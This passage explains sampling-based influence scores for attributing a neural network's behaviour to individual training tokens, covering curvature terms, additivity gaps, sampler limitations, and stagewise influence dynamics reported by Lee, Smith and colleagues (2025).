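If the cloud is Gaussian with inverse covariance M, and the losses and the query are linear, the score is q·M⁻¹g_t, which is again the influence function. For the earlier M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the shares are 0 and 2. Curvature adds a term to the score. If the query has second derivatives −I and each token's log-probability has −g_tg_tᵀ/3, as in the previous section's examples, the shares become 0.833 and 2.167, which sum to 3. Token 1's share is no longer zero because the curvature of its loss and of the query makes them vary together as the weights move.

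Although the scores add up exactly, the effects of removing tokens one at a time need not add up to the effect of removing them together. The scores are rates of change at full weight, and dropping a token changes the cloud for all the others, much as refitting M did. This interaction can also be computed from the cloud. Differentiating a second time, with respect to another token's weight, gives the average product of three deviations from the mean, those of the two token losses and the query. To leading order, the additivity gap is minus this average. The same samples could be used to estimate it, though it will probably take more samples than a covariance does.

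The method draws the samples by running noisy gradient descent that keeps pulling the weights back towards w*. At each draw, it uses forward passes to record the loss of every token in the training and query texts, which gives the influence of every training token on every query token at once. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the strongest links included translations ("She" and "elle") and numbers with their spellings ("3" and "three"). These results are correlations, meaning each covariance is divided by the standard deviations of the two tokens' losses. Like cosines, correlations add up to the sequence's value only if we weight each one, here by the token's standard deviation relative to the sequence's.

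The method assumes that the sampler explores the cloud properly, which is hard to guarantee for neural networks. The results also depend on γ, a temperature setting and the step size, and there is no rigorous account of how to choose them. Using the scores to predict the results of retraining also assumes that ordinary training behaves like sampling from such a cloud. The formula leaves out Adam's divisor, clipping and the order of the data, so the scores can't be used to divide up a particular training step. The scores did about as well as EK-FAC in retraining tests, but those tests used a small image classifier, with whole images as the units.

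Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, followed these scores through training. In a small network that learned the features of animals and plants, the "dog" example helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered this learning later, when it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. Removing an example for a short period had the largest effect when its influence was at its peak. In language models, the influence of tokens with structural roles, such as delimiters, changed suddenly at known stages of training.

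Lee and colleagues suggest that the peaks occur because the cloud splits between two solutions during a transition. The split adds a term to the covariance equal to the product of the two solutions' probabilities, the difference between their losses on the training token, and the difference between their losses on the query. If the probabilities are equal and the loss differences are 2 and 3, this term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 1.5. It still adds up over tokens, but it can't be calculated from gradients at a single set of weights. A token share or additivity gap measured at one checkpoint may therefore differ in size, or even sign, at the next.
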